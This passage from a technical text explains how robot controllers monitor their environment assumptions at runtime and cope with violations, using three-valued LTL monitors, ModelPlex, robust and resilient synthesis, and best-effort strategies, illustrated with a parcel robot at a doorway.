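An assumption that was true when the designer inspected the building can become false while the robot is operating. If the door's sensor fails, Assumption 1 no longer holds, and the proof that relies on it no longer applies. The robot can detect this only from its own observations, so designers add a monitor that compares each new observation with the assumptions.

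### One observation at a time

Under Assumption 1, the door is open at the next step whenever the robot is in the doorway. A monitor for this needs only three states:

- *Clear*: the robot was not in the doorway at the last step.
- *Armed*: the robot was in the doorway at the last step, so the door has to be open now.
- *Violated*: the door was closed when it had to be open.

At each step the monitor reads the door's position and the robot's location, updates its state and outputs a verdict. If it is armed and the door is closed, it moves to "violated" and stays there. Otherwise it becomes armed if the robot is now in the doorway, and clear if not.

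| Step | Door | Robot | New state | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | closed | A | clear | inconclusive |
| 1 | open | doorway | armed | inconclusive |
| 2 | open | B | clear | inconclusive |
| 3 | open | doorway | armed | inconclusive |
| 4 | closed | doorway | violated | false |

The transition from step 3 to step 4 refutes the assumption. No run can confirm it, because even if the door has not closed on the robot in a thousand passes, it may do so on the next.

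This monitor reports the violation at the earliest possible step, but by then the robot is stuck in the doorway with the door closed, which the guarantee was supposed to rule out. Preventing this would require a warning before the robot enters, so predicting a violation is a separate problem from detecting one.

### Three verdicts

Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2011), in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, showed how to build a monitor for any LTL formula. Since LTL describes infinite runs and a monitor only ever sees a finite one, they use three verdicts. The verdict is "true" if every infinite continuation of the observed run satisfies the formula, "false" if none does, and "inconclusive" otherwise. Their method works as follows:

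1. Translate the formula and its negation into two Büchi automata.
2. In each automaton, mark the states from which it can still accept some infinite run.
3. During execution, feed every observation to both automata, and keep track of the marked states that each could be in.
4. If the automaton for the formula has no marked state left, output "false". If the automaton for the negation has none left, output "true". Otherwise, output "inconclusive".

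The marking in step 2 makes the monitor report a violation as soon as the observations imply one. Formula progression, which the planners in an earlier section used to discard runs, can take longer to detect one. Bauer and colleagues give the example G(p ∨ F false), which is equivalent to G p. If p is false at some step, no continuation can satisfy the formula. But progression leaves F false unchanged at every later step, so a program that waits for the whole formula to become "false" would never report the violation unless it also simplified the formula.

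In the worst case, the size of the finished monitor is doubly exponential in the length of the formula. Bauer and colleagues tested how much this matters on the 97 usable LTL formulas in a public collection of specifications from real projects. For 54 of them, the number of states in the monitor was in the same range as the length of the formula.

For 43 others, the monitor had a single state that always output "inconclusive". Assumption 2, that the door is open infinitely often, produces such a monitor. It is a liveness assumption, so no finite run can refute it. No finite run can confirm it either, because a door that has opened many times could stay closed from now on. Bauer and colleagues call a finite run "ugly" if no continuation of it can lead to a verdict of "true" or "false", and a formula is monitorable if it has no ugly runs. Assumption 2 is not monitorable, since every finite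 run is ugly for it.

Every safety assumption is monitorable, but a monitor can miss violations of some other monitorable formulas. Suppose the designer joins Assumptions 1 and 2 into one formula with "and". The result is monitorable because at any point the door could still close on the robot and produce the verdict "false". But if the door jams while the robot is waiting in room A, the joint formula is false and the monitor outputs "inconclusive" forever. A designer checking whether the assumptions are monitorable should therefore check each one separately.

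### Deadlines

Designers usually replace a liveness assumption with a deadline. For example, they assume that the door opens within a certain number of steps after the robot starts waiting, rather than that it eventually opens. This is a safety assumption, so the monitor can detect a violation just by counting steps. Bauer and colleagues also extend their construction to a logic with real-valued time, so the deadline can be in seconds.

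Choosing how many steps the robot should wait before concluding that the door is jammed is hard. Suppose that while the robot waits, a working door opens with probability 0.05 at each step, independently of what happened before. The average wait is then 20 steps, but some waits are much longer. The probability that a working door stays closed for k steps is 0.95ᵏ, so a limit of 60 steps gives a false alarm in about 4.6% of waits, and a limit of 90 steps in about 1%. If the door jams just as the robot starts waiting, the robot finds out only when it reaches the limit. Each further tenfold reduction in false alarms adds about 45 steps to this delay.

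Even a low false-alarm rate can mean that most alarms are false, if jams are rare. Suppose that the door jams in one wait out of every 1,000:

| Deadline | False alarms per 1,000 waits | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 60 steps | 46 | 1 in 47 |
| 90 steps | 10 | 1 in 11 |
| 135 steps | 1 | 1 in 2 |

The best deadline depends on what the robot does after an alarm. If it only sends a message to the building's staff, someone has to read 46 useless messages for every useful one. If it takes a slightly longer route, false alarms hardly matter.

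These figures depend on a new assumption about the door, that its openings are independent. If people use the door only during the day, the average over 24 hours might still be one opening in 20 steps, but nearly every wait at night would end in an alarm. An alarm shows only that the door has violated the stronger assumption that the designer substituted for Assumption 2. Assumption 2 itself may still hold, since the door may open one step after the deadline.

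### Hidden facts and the "out of model" verdict

The monitors described so far observe every relevant fact directly. When some facts are hidden, a monitor needs a model of the system to infer them. *Assumption-Based Runtime Verification with Partial Observability and Resets* (Cimatti, Tian and Tonetta, 2019) gives the monitor such a model and treats it as an assumption that may turn out to be false.

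Their monitor keeps two belief states. One contains the situations that fit the model and the observations so far, and from which the run can still satisfy the monitored property. The other contains those from which the run can still violate it. After each observation, the monitor computes which situations the model allows next and discards the ones that don't match what it observed. Four verdicts are possible:

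| Can still satisfy | Can still violate | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| some situations | some situations | unknown |
| some situations | none | satisfied, if the model is right |
| none | some situations | violated, if the model is right |
| none | none | out of model |

The monitor outputs "out of model" when nothing in the model explains the observations, which means the model is wrong. A designer who only wants to check the model can monitor the trivial property "true", and the monitor will then output either "satisfied" or "out of model". The time the monitor needs to process each observation doesn't grow with the length of the run.

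In the earlier gripper example, where the model allows at most one slip, a light reading after the second attempt fits no situation the model allows, so the verdict is "out of model". Without that second weighing, the verdict never appears. It therefore catches a false assumption only if the failure shows up in the observations, and safe plans include actions that reveal such failures.

A model can also help a monitor reach a verdict earlier. Cimatti and colleagues tested this on a simulated assembly line, where bottles receive a red ingredient at the first position and a green one at the second. Each bottle must contain both when it reaches the third. Faults can interrupt the filling, and the monitor can't observe them. In one run, a fault occurred at state 4, and an ordinary monitor reported the violation at state 10, when the bottle reached the last position. The monitor with the model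 reported it at state 6, because in the model a bottle that misses an ingredient never gets it later. That would leave time to take the bottle off the line.

This early verdict depends on the model being right. If a worker noticed the bottle and filled it by hand, the verdict "violated" would be wrong. The monitor would output "out of model" once it observed the full bottle, but by then someone might have thrown away a good bottle. A later observation can replace either "true" or "false" with "out of model", whereas both verdicts are final in ordinary three-valued monitoring.

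Assumptions can also make a property monitorable. A monitor normally can't reach a verdict on "Every request eventually gets an answer". But if the system can start answering at most twice, a request that arrives after the second answer has ended shows that the property is false. Cimatti and colleagues added an assumption of this kind to 55 common LTL patterns. It made eight patterns monitorable, and fifteen could get a verdict earlier. For ten of those fifteen, though, the assumption made a difference in at most 50 of 500 random runs.

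Their monitors can also be reset after someone repairs a fault. A reset makes the monitor evaluate the property afresh from the current step, but keeps what it has inferred about the past. Suppose the property is that no fuse ever blows, and the model allows at most one blown fuse. When a fuse blows, the verdict is "violated". After a reset, the verdict is "satisfied", because the model rules out a second blown fuse. If another fuse blows anyway, the verdict is "out of model". Restarting the monitor from scratch would erase the record of the first blown fuse, so the monitor would treat the second as the first.

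Later work applies the same idea to richer kinds of data. Cimatti, Tian and Tonetta extend it to systems with infinitely many states in *Assumption-Based Runtime Verification of Infinite-State Systems* (2021). In *Symbolic Runtime Verification for Monitoring under Uncertainties and Assumptions* (2022), Kallwies, Leucker and Sánchez represent imprecise or missing inputs as unknowns in a formula, which the monitor solves again as observations arrive. For some kinds of data, including yes-or-no values and linear arithmetic, they keep the formula from growing, so the monitor needs only constant memory. *Exploiting Assumptions for Effective Monitoring of Real-Time Properties under Partial Observability* (2024) also allows for uncertainty about when an event happened. Its experiments again produced earlier verdicts, but the method still scales poorly when the assumption consists of several interacting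 automata. Bollig's lecture notes, *Runtime Verification* (2026), treat monitoring and fault diagnosis together as problems of reasoning from partial information.

### Checking a physical model

Proofs about systems that change continuously, such as a moving robot or the water level in a tank, rely on equations. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) describes a method for deriving runtime checks from the model used in the safety proof. In its main example, a controller measures the water level x in a tank and sets the flow f, which is positive when water comes in and negative when it drains. The controller runs at least once every ε seconds. If it always chooses a flow between −1 and (m − x)/ε, the level provably never exceeds the maximum m.

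The obvious thing to monitor is whether the level is below m. But when that check fails, the tank has already overflowed. ModelPlex instead checks whether the model can explain how the system got from the previous readings to the current ones. It derives the check in four steps:

1. Write down the claim that some run of the model leads from the old readings to the new ones.
2. Reduce the claim to a single control cycle.
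3. Solve the equations for that cycle. For the tank, the new level is the old level plus the flow times the elapsed time.
4. Have a theorem prover simplify the claim until only arithmetic is left.

The theorem prover can't prove the remaining arithmetic for all readings, since some readings don't fit the model. The monitor therefore evaluates it on the actual ones. If x is the old level, and x⁺, f⁺ and t⁺ are the new level, the flow and the elapsed time, the check for the tank is:

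−1 ≤ f⁺ ≤ (m − x)/ε, x⁺ = x + f⁺t⁺, x ≥ 0, x⁺ ≥ 0 and 0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ ε

Mitsch and Platzer prove that if the system starts in a permitted state and every pair of consecutive readings passes the check, the system is safe at the latest reading. Evaluating the check takes little time because it is just arithmetic on known numbers. Deriving it is also fairly quick. In four case studies, their program derived a check on the controller's commands in 0.3 to 23.4 seconds.

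This check on the whole model is the first of three monitors in ModelPlex. A second monitor compares each command with the model's limits before the command reaches the valve. In a simulation using both, the controller ran every two seconds and the tank's maximum level was 1. After 4 seconds, the controller chose an unsafe flow, and the command monitor blocked it. After 12 seconds, an unexpected inflow of 1/20 per second began. The model monitor detected it at 14 seconds, when the next readings arrived, and the system switched to a safe action in time to prevent an overflow.

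The model monitor detected the disturbance in time only because the tank wasn't nearly full. The disturbance adds 0.1 to the level in two seconds. If the controller had chosen the largest permitted flow, the level at the next reading would have been exactly 1 without the disturbance and 1.1 with it. The monitor would have detected the disturbance just as quickly, but after the overflow.

ModelPlex therefore has a third monitor, which checks before each command whether the system would stay safe until the next reading even if reality deviated from the model by up to a stated amount. If the unexpected inflow is at most δ, the largest flow the monitor can allow is (m − x)/ε − δ. With the tank half full and two seconds between readings, a δ of 0.05 lowers the limit from 0.25 to 0.20. The tank then stays safe during the cycle in which the disturbance begins, and the model monitor can detect the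 disturbance afterwards. This requires knowing δ, and Mitsch and Platzer point out that no guarantee is possible if reality may be arbitrarily far from the model.

The parcel robot could use the same approach at the doorway. Suppose the door takes four seconds to close and the robot needs three to drive through. If the robot enters only when the door is fully open and not moving, it gets through even if the sensor has failed. The robot still relies on an assumption about the door's speed, but that is probably easier to verify than the reliability of a sensor.

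Because of noise, real readings will almost never satisfy x⁺ = x + f⁺t⁺ exactly, so a monitor that requires equality would raise constant false alarms. Mitsch and Platzer include the expected sensor error and disturbance in the model, so that only larger deviations cause an alarm. This has the same drawback as a longer deadline. A monitor that tolerated an error of 0.1 in the level would have missed the disturbance in the simulation. The later *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends the method to systems that the monitor can only partly observe.

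### Combining uncertain evidence

When the evidence about an assumption is too weak for a yes-or-no verdict, a monitor can output a probability instead. In *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021) first verify a system under explicit assumptions. They then build a monitor for each assumption to estimate the probability that the assumption holds, and combine the estimates into a single confidence that the proof applies.

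Each monitor has to be calibrated, so that when it outputs 0.8, the assumption holds about 80% of the time. Ruchkin and colleagues calibrate the monitors by using recorded runs to adjust their raw outputs. If the proof needs two assumptions, they can then multiply the two confidences, so that 0.9 and 0.8 give 0.72. Multiplying is correct if the assumptions fail independently. They also tried a weighted average, which is less suitable because with equal weights, confidences of 0.95 and 0.1 average to 0.525, even though one assumption is very likely false.

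The method was tested on two simulated systems controlled by neural networks. One is a car with a weak engine that must reach the top of a hill within 110 steps. The other is an underwater vehicle that must stay between 10 and 50 metres from a pipeline, and whose fin gets stuck in a third of the runs. In both, one monitor estimates whether the system's state (for the car, its starting position and sensor errors) lies in the range that the proof covers. It simulates many possible states and gives more weight to those that explain the observations well. The other monitor tests whether the last few observations are consistent with the model's equations.

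The table shows how well each monitor predicted whether a run would be safe. The score is the probability that the monitor gives a higher confidence to a randomly chosen safe case than to an unsafe one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Monitor | Car | Underwater vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| State in the verified range | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Consistent with the model | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Product of the two | 0.78 | 0.82 |
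| Weighted average | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| Bayesian combination | 0.76 | 0.92 |

The Bayesian combination did best on the underwater vehicle, but it needs recordings of both monitors running together. The product combination only needs each monitor to be calibrated separately, so different teams can develop the monitors.

Predicting safety from assumptions works only if broken assumptions usually lead to harm. Otherwise, even a perfect assumption monitor would mostly raise alarms about runs that end well. In these tests, broken assumptions usually did lead to harm. When they failed, the car succeeded only 18% of the time and the underwater vehicle stayed safe only 6% of the time.

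The combined monitors could still be badly overconfident. For the car, the product overestimated the chance of safety by about 18 percentage points in its worst confidence range. Ruchkin and colleagues penalised overconfidence more heavily during calibration to correct this, but the gap barely changed because one of the monitors became less conservative at confidences above 90%. They suggest using such monitors for early warning rather than for final decisions about safety. The scores also don't measure the delay between an assumption failing and an alarm, which depends on the confidence threshold the designer sets for the robot to react.

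### Failures that nobody listed

All these monitors check conditions that someone has written down, either as separate assumptions or as a model. Assumption-alignment tracking applies this idea to a robot's whole decision-making program. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen and Ahmed, 2024) describes a designer identifying the assumptions that the robot's algorithms need to work and writing a yes-or-no check for each. While the robot is working, the results show whether it can still expect to do its task. For the parcel robot, the checks might cover Assumptions 1 and 2, as well as whether the map matches the walls the robot detects and whether its wheels grip the floor.

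Israelsen and Ahmed object that it is generally hard to capture all the assumptions in an algorithm's design, and that a sophisticated robot may rely on a very large number of them. A robot can pass every check and still fail because of something nobody thought of. They propose a complementary method in which the robot evaluates its own model of the decision problem and reports its confidence that it can do the task.

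Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2023), in *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents*, use surprise to decide when a robot should reassess its confidence in finishing its task. A fast statistical test compares the robot's observations with its model's predictions, and the robot makes the reassessment if the two differ too much. They tried the method in a simulated delivery task.

A test like this can catch failures that aren't on any list. If a wet floor makes the parcel robot's trips take twice as long as predicted, the test can raise an alarm even though no assumption mentions the floor. But the alarm doesn't identify the cause, and a harmless change, such as a new carpet that slows the robot slightly, might also trigger it. A monitor for a stated assumption identifies which condition failed, and therefore which part of the proof no longer applies. A designer can run both, and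 add a new assumption to the list whenever the general test catches something the specific monitors missed.

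## Controllers built to tolerate broken assumptions

When a monitor reports that the door has closed on the robot, an ordinary synthesized controller may have no next move. GR(1) synthesis computes moves only for inputs that the assumptions allow, so the doorway controller has no transition for a door that closes while the robot is in the doorway. The robot's software would have to halt or make a move that no proof covers.

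A designer can fill in the missing transitions, but the specification puts no requirements on them once an assumption has failed. Bloem and colleagues give the example of a flight control system that assumes fewer than 100 planes arrive at once. If too many arrive, it could stop serving planes altogether and still satisfy its specification. Real tools produce such systems. In *Specification-Centered Robustness*, Bloem, Chatterjee and colleagues report synthesized systems with a "sulk state" that the system enters at the environment's first mistake and never leaves.

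Deleting the assumption before synthesis rarely helps, because designers usually add an assumption only when they need it. Cooperative synthesis, like that of Majumdar and colleagues, keeps the controller from causing a violation but doesn't determine what happens after the environment causes one by itself. The designs below prepare for violations before the robot starts, whereas *Automated Robot Recovery from Assumption Violations of High-Level Specifications* (2024) describes changing the specification after a violation occurs.

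### Counting errors on both sides

Bloem, Greimel and colleagues (2009), in *Synthesizing Robust Systems*, require that a small error by the environment cause only a small error by the system. The designer supplies two error functions. For a run w, dₑ(w) measures the environment's errors and dₛ(w) measures the system's, and neither can decrease as the run gets longer. A controller is robust if dₛ is finite on every run where dₑ is finite, so it has to recover at some point after the environment's last mistake. It is k-robust if there is a constant d such that every finite run w satisfies

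dₛ(w) ≤ k · dₑ(w) + d

A smaller k is better. The constant d would allow a few errors even in a perfect environment, so the designer can separately require that the system make no errors when the environment makes none.

Their example is an arbiter with two clients. It must grant each request at the next step and must never grant both clients at once, and the designer assumes that the clients never make requests at the same time. Three controllers all satisfy this specification, but they respond differently to simultaneous requests:

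- One controller grants client 1 forever after a single simultaneous request. If client 2 then keeps asking, one environment error leads to infinitely many system errors, so this controller isn't robust.
- Another ends up granting nobody if both clients make requests at every step. It makes two errors for each environment error and is 2-robust.
- The best one grants client 1 and ignores client 2 for that step. It makes one error for each environment error and is 1-robust.

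To find the smallest possible k, a program solves a game in which every transition has a system cost and an environment cost, and the controller minimizes the long-run ratio between them. To test whether the controller can keep the ratio at or below a/b, the program gives each transition a single weight:

b × (system cost) − a × (environment cost)

It then checks whether the controller can keep the average weight at or below zero, a well-studied problem called a mean-payoff game. In the arbiter example, suppose both clients make requests at every step and the program tests a ratio of 1. A controller that grants nobody has a weight of 2 − 1 = 1 per step and fails the test, while one that grants client 1 has a weight of 1 − 1 = 0 and passes. A binary search over the possible ratios finds the smallest one that passes.

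The running time is polynomial in the size of the game but also grows with the size of the costs. If the designer needs a robust controller but any k will do, a simpler game is enough, and solving it takes time quadratic in the number of states of the error specification.

Whether a controller is robust depends on how the designer counts errors. Under the original doorway rules, the robot can't move while the door is closed, so it is trapped if the door closes on it and jams. Suppose the designer counts one environment error for each step at which Assumption 1 fails, and one system error for each step the robot spends in the closed doorway. Assumption 1 fails at every step of the jam, because the robot is still in the doorway. The two counts rise together, so a controller can be 1-robust even if the robot stays trapped forever. If the designer instead counts one environment error per closure,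 a permanent jam produces one environment error and infinitely many system errors, and no controller that makes deliveries is robust.

Bloem and his co-authors also prove that if each error counts as 1 and returns the specification to its initial state, every realizable specification has a 1-robust controller, which a program can find in linear time. This suits an arbiter, which can discard a failed request and start again. It suits a robot less well, because resetting the specification does not free a robot that is trapped in a doorway.

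Bloem, Gamauf and colleagues (2012), in *Synthesizing Robust Systems with RATSY*, extended a GR(1) synthesis tool to produce robust controllers, which make only finitely many safety errors if the environment makes only finitely many. In their tests on arbiters, robust synthesis took longer and produced larger circuits, but the simulated systems usually made at most one error while recovering from an environment error.

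Counting errors step by step doesn't work for liveness assumptions, since there is no step at which they fail. In *Robustness in the Presence of Liveness*, Bloem, Chatterjee and colleagues count broken assumptions instead. Their definition sets the minimum number of guarantees the system must still meet for each number of broken assumptions. Suppose a robot passes parcels through two hatches, and the designer assumes that each hatch is open infinitely often. If the first hatch jams, an ordinary GR(1) controller may wait at it forever, even though the second keeps opening. The designer can rule this out by requiring the robot to keep serving at least one hatch if at least one keeps opening. A controller that serves whichever open hatch has waited longest meets both this requirement and the original one. The journal article *Synthesizing robust systems* combines this measure with the one for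 safety and gives a synthesis procedure for GR(1).

*Robustness-by-Construction Synthesis* (Nayak, Neider and Zimmermann, 2022) uses a version of LTL with five truth values instead of two. From highest to lowest, the values of G p correspond to p holding always, from some point on, infinitely often, at least once, or never. An implication is fully true only if its second half has at least as high a value as its first. So if a door is assumed always to behave properly but does so only from some point on, the robot must also behave properly from some point on.

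### A limited number of violations at a time

Resilience is stricter than robustness, which allows a controller to make errors of its own after a violation. A resilient controller must keep all its guarantees as long as violations are rare enough. *A Game-Theoretic Foundation for the Maximum Software Resilience against Dense Errors* defines a system as k-resilient if it can recover from any number of waves of up to k errors, provided that short error-free intervals separate the waves.

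Ehlers and Topcu adapted this definition to GR(1) in 2014. As Bloem and colleagues summarize it, the controller must meet its guarantees if at most k violations of safety assumptions occur between quiet periods, and each quiet period is long enough for it to recover. The method modifies the specification so that a standard GR(1) algorithm can find the controller. Sometimes a controller can tolerate violations of either of two assumptions, but not both. The method then gives the designer every set of assumptions whose violations can be tolerated together and to which no other assumption can be added.

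For a task that only requires avoiding bad states, a program can calculate how many violations each state can absorb by working backwards:

1. Find the losing states, from which the controller can't avoid a bad state even if no more violations occur.
2. Give the number 0 to every other state from which one violation can lead to a losing state, and to every state from which the controller can't avoid those states.
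3. Give the number 1 to every remaining state from which one violation can lead to a state numbered 0, and again to every state from which the controller can't avoid those states.
4. Continue with 2, 3 and so on until no new states get a number. The states left over can absorb any number of violations.

*Low-Effort Specification Debugging and Analysis* (Ehlers and Raman, 2014) uses resilience to find a mistake in a specification. A robot moves on a grid, must visit a certain region whenever it receives an order, and must never hit an obstacle. The designer assumes that each move takes the robot where the controller intended. The region is one cell away from the obstacle, so the robot should tolerate only one wrong move, but the analysis showed that it could tolerate five. The robot receives orders only after signalling that it is ready, and the designer had forgotten to require that it keep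 signalling, so it could avoid going near the obstacle by never signalling. With that requirement added, the robot could tolerate only one wrong move.

### One unexpected closure in the doorway

Under the original rules, the parcel robot can't absorb even one closure, because it has no legal move when the door closes on it. Suppose the door is light enough for a robot caught in the doorway to reverse out. The designer makes three changes:

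- Assumption 1 becomes G((inDoorway ∧ open) → X open), meaning that the door doesn't close on the robot. In its old form, the assumption would fail again if the door was still closed one step later, so one closure could count as two violations.
- If the robot was in the doorway with the door closed at the last step, it may now move back to the room it came from, even if the door is still closed. An extra variable records which room that is.
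- The safety guarantee G(inDoorway → open) becomes G((inDoorway ∧ ¬open) → X ¬inDoorway). The robot may be caught in a closed doorway for one step, but it has to be out at the next.

The robot must still visit both rooms infinitely often. A run with one closure could look like this:

| Step | Door | Robot | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | open | doorway | the robot enters from A |
| 1 | closed | doorway | the door closes on the robot |
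| 2 | closed | A | the robot backs out |
| 3 | closed | A | the robot waits |
| 4 | open | doorway | the robot tries again |
| 5 | open | B | the door stays open and the robot gets through |

The new guarantee is weaker only when the assumption fails. The robot can't enter a closed doorway, so it can be in one only if the door closed while the robot was there.

This controller can tolerate any finite number of closures in a row because it tries again after each one, so it is k-resilient for every k. But if the door closes every time the robot enters, there is never a long enough quiet period, and the robot keeps trying without delivering anything. A door that stays closed forever also stops deliveries, but this violates Assumption 2, a liveness assumption, and k-resilience limits only violations of safety assumptions.

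Another method, also described by Bloem and his co-authors, adds recovery transitions to a controller after synthesis. This would be enough in the doorway, because the robot can cross as usual and reverse if necessary. But recovery transitions don't change what the controller does before a violation. If the grid robot's normal route passes right next to the obstacle, a wrong move there causes a collision that no later transition can undo. A k-resilient controller would choose a route farther from the obstacle from the start.

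*Synthesizing Optimally Resilient Controllers* (2017) looks for strategies that withstand as many disturbances as possible, including ones the model doesn't describe in detail. It shows that, for a wide range of goals, these strategies need no more memory than ordinary winning strategies, and computing them adds only polynomial overhead. *Enhancing tolerance to unexpected jumps in GR(1) games* (2017) makes GR(1) strategies tolerate a limited number of jumps to unexpected states, and tests this on a robot in a grid.

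Counting violations is a crude measure if some do more harm than others. *Safe Environmental Envelopes of Discrete Systems* (2023) defines robustness as the largest set of deviations from the environment model under which a design still has a required property. A designer could use this definition to compare a robot that can reverse out of the doorway with one that can't, even if both perform perfectly when the door works as expected.

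### Different goals for different assumptions

In multi-tier control, the designer writes several specifications, pairing stronger assumptions with more ambitious goals. The goals paired with weaker assumptions are those the system should still achieve when the stronger assumptions fail. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (D'Ippolito, Braberman and colleagues, 2014) introduced a framework for combining models with different assumptions and risks, and for generating strategies from them by controller synthesis.

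The parcel robot could have two tiers:

| Tier | Assumptions about the door | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Upper | It doesn't close on the robot, and it is open infinitely often. | The robot keeps visiting both rooms and is never in a closed doorway. |
| Lower | None | The robot never spends two steps in a row in a closed doorway. |

Suppose the robot can also tow a trailer, which lets it carry more parcels but keeps it from reversing. Under the upper tier's assumptions, towing is safe because the robot never needs to reverse. A controller synthesized for the upper tier alone might therefore take the trailer into the doorway. If the door then closed, no controller could meet the lower tier's guarantee. The tiers therefore have to be solved together, so that the robot enters only if it could still meet the lower guarantee after a closure, which in this example means leaving the trailer behind.

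*Multi-tier Automated Planning for Adaptive Behavior* (Ciolek, D'Ippolito and colleagues, 2020) applies the idea to planning by translating a problem with several tiers into a single nondeterministic planning problem in which some actions are fair and others aren't. In the doorway example, waiting at a closed door can be fair because the door eventually opens. When the robot stands in the doorway, the lower tier allows the door to either stay open or close. If a planner treated standing there as fair too, its plan could rely on some attempt to cross succeeding, which the lower tier doesn't assume. The plan might even depend on the door closing, like the earlier plan that depended on the gripper slipping.

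If the door breaks the upper tier's assumptions, the robot may stop making deliveries, but it still gets out of the doorway. The lower tier assumes nothing about how the door moves, but it relies on the robot being able to reverse. A heavier door that pinned the robot in place would break the assumptions of both tiers, and the designer would need a third tier to specify what should happen then.

### Best-effort strategies

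Tiers require the designer to decide in advance what to settle for. Best-effort synthesis keeps the original goal and looks for a strategy that can't be improved on, even if that strategy can't guarantee success. *Best-Effort Synthesis* (Aminof, De Giacomo and Rubin, 2021) studies this approach for environment assumptions written in LTL.

One strategy dominates another if it achieves the goal against every permitted environment strategy that the other succeeds against, and against at least one more. A strategy is best-effort if no other strategy dominates it. A winning strategy achieves the goal against every permitted environment strategy. If a winning strategy exists, the best-effort strategies are exactly the winning ones. If none exists, an ordinary synthesis tool returns nothing, but a best-effort tool still returns a strategy.

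For example, suppose the robot can reverse and the designer drops the assumption that the door doesn't close on it. No controller can then guarantee deliveries, because the door may close every time. Suppose two controllers both send the robot in whenever the door is open. After a closure, the first backs the robot out and tries again, while the second backs it out and parks it for good. The first succeeds under every door behavior where the second succeeds, and also when the door closes on the robot only once. The second is therefore not best-effort. Both controllers are correct under the original assumptions, so ordinary synthesis could return either one.

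A best-effort strategy always exists. *LTLf Best-Effort Synthesis in Nondeterministic Planning Domains* (2023) proves this for planning by classifying each history (everything that has happened so far) by whether the agent can enforce the goal from there, can reach it only with the environment's help, or cannot reach it. The proof starts with any strategy, looks for a history where it does worse than it could, and replaces it from that point on with a better one. Repeating this for other histories gives a best-effort strategy in the limit. *LTLf Adaptive Synthesis for Multi-Tier Goals in Nondeterministic Domains* (2025) points out that if the environment's behaviour makes the goal enforceable partway through, a best-effort strategy will enforce it from then on.

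Aminof, De Giacomo and Rubin proved that best-effort synthesis takes doubly exponential time in the worst case, like ordinary LTL synthesis. In planning, the time is doubly exponential in the size of the goal but only singly exponential in the size of the planning model. *Symbolic LTLf Best-Effort Synthesis* (2023) compared three implementations for goals that a run must achieve in finite time. Each implementation solves three games. The fastest uses the same set of game states for all three, and it computed best-effort strategies faster than leading tools computed ordinary winning ones.

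A designer can also describe expected and exceptional behaviour separately, and look for one strategy that makes its best effort under both descriptions. The persistent robot does this if the door is expected not to close on it but may do so in exceptional cases. *Synthesizing Best-effort Strategies under Multiple Environment Specifications* (Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2021) treats the general problem, in which the assumptions may contradict each other. When they do, there may be no such strategy. One example is a robot that can't reverse and must allow for both the sensor door and the timer door from the section on computing assumptions. Deliveries are possible under either assumption, so a best-effort strategy for both would have to guarantee them in both cases, which no controller can do.

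Best-effort strategies aren't always sensible, because dominance ignores how likely each environment is. If the door may close on the robot at any time, entering only after the door has been open for a thousand steps in a row is also a best-effort strategy. Some possible door would always let a robot using this strategy through and trap any robot that entered earlier. The definition of k-robustness has the opposite weakness, since it considers only the worst case. Requiring the best possible error ratio against each environment would address this, but Bloem and colleagues (2009) report that undominated strategies don't always exist for such ratios.

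Under dominance, all failures also count as equally bad. Suppose again that the robot can't reverse and the door may close on it. A robot that stays in room A never achieves the goal, while one that enters achieves it if the door stays open. A best-effort robot must therefore be prepared to enter at some point, even though it may get trapped. The designer could make "never get trapped" a lower goal that the robot must enforce first, but then it would stay in A and deliver nothing.

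Bloem and his co-authors describe a method by Li and colleagues that relies on a human operator. The controller compares the environment's behaviour with a counterstrategy and, some steps before a possible failure, asks the operator to take over. This works well if an environment that is about to cause a failure looks different from a harmless one. In the doorway example, the counterstrategy keeps the door open until the robot has entered, as a working door might, so the robot would have to call the operator before every crossing.

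## Repairing a controller after an assumption breaks

The controllers in the previous section cope best with temporary violations. If the sensor on the door has failed for good, Assumption 1 stays false, and a robot that keeps retrying may never deliver another parcel. The robot needs a new controller, synthesized from a specification that describes how the door now behaves.

*Correct High-level Robot Behavior in Environments with Unexpected Events* (Wong, Ehlers and Kress-Gazit, 2014) presents a way to repair a controller while the robot is working. The controller includes recovery transitions, so that after the environment violates an assumption, the robot can still make progress towards its goals where possible. A program keeps a set of candidate assumptions and updates a candidate whenever the robot observes something that contradicts it. Designers who don't know how the environment behaves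 can therefore start with a guess and let observations correct it.

If a corrected assumption is too weak for the task, the method prompts a person for help. In the journal version, *Resilient, Provably-Correct, and High-Level Robot Behaviors* (2018), the controller maintains its safety constraints during a temporary violation of an assumption. If the new specification is unrealizable, an analysis of the cause helps the user add a liveness assumption.

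### Weakening an assumption by one transition

Meng and Kress-Gazit build on this method in *Automated Robot Recovery from Assumption Violations of High-Level Specifications* and give an exact formula for the weakening. At each step, their program records the inputs before the step, the robot's outputs, and the inputs after it. A monitor checks this record against every safety assumption. If the record violates an assumption G ψ, the program does the following:

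1. It replaces G ψ with G(ψ ∨ r), where r gives the value of every variable in the record. The new assumption permits everything the old one did, plus the one transition that the robot has just observed.
2. It makes the current situation the new starting point, so that the robot can carry on from where it is.
3. It moves the goal that the robot was pursuing to the front of the list.
4. It synthesizes a new controller and compiles a new monitor.

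To see how this works on the doorway, suppose that the building's staff usually prop the door open, and the designer starts with the assumption that the door is always open. The robot's rules and goals are the original ones. The first controller never waits, since it has no reason to. Then the following happens:

| What the robot observes | What the weakened assumption now allows | Result |
|---|---|---|
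| The door closes while the robot is in A. | The door may close then, but must open again one step later. | Realizable. The new controller waits one step. |
| The door stays closed for a second step. | The door may stay closed forever while the robot is in A. | Unrealizable. A person has to help. |
| Later, the door closes while the robot is in B. | The same closure is allowed with the robot in B. | Realizable |
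| The door stays closed with the robot in B. | The door may do anything while the robot is in either room. | Realizable |

After the second observation, no controller can guarantee deliveries, because the weakened assumption allows the door to stay closed forever. The person asked might know that people use the door all day, and add Assumption 2, that the door is open infinitely often. With that assumption, the two observations in room B no longer prevent a controller from guaranteeing deliveries.

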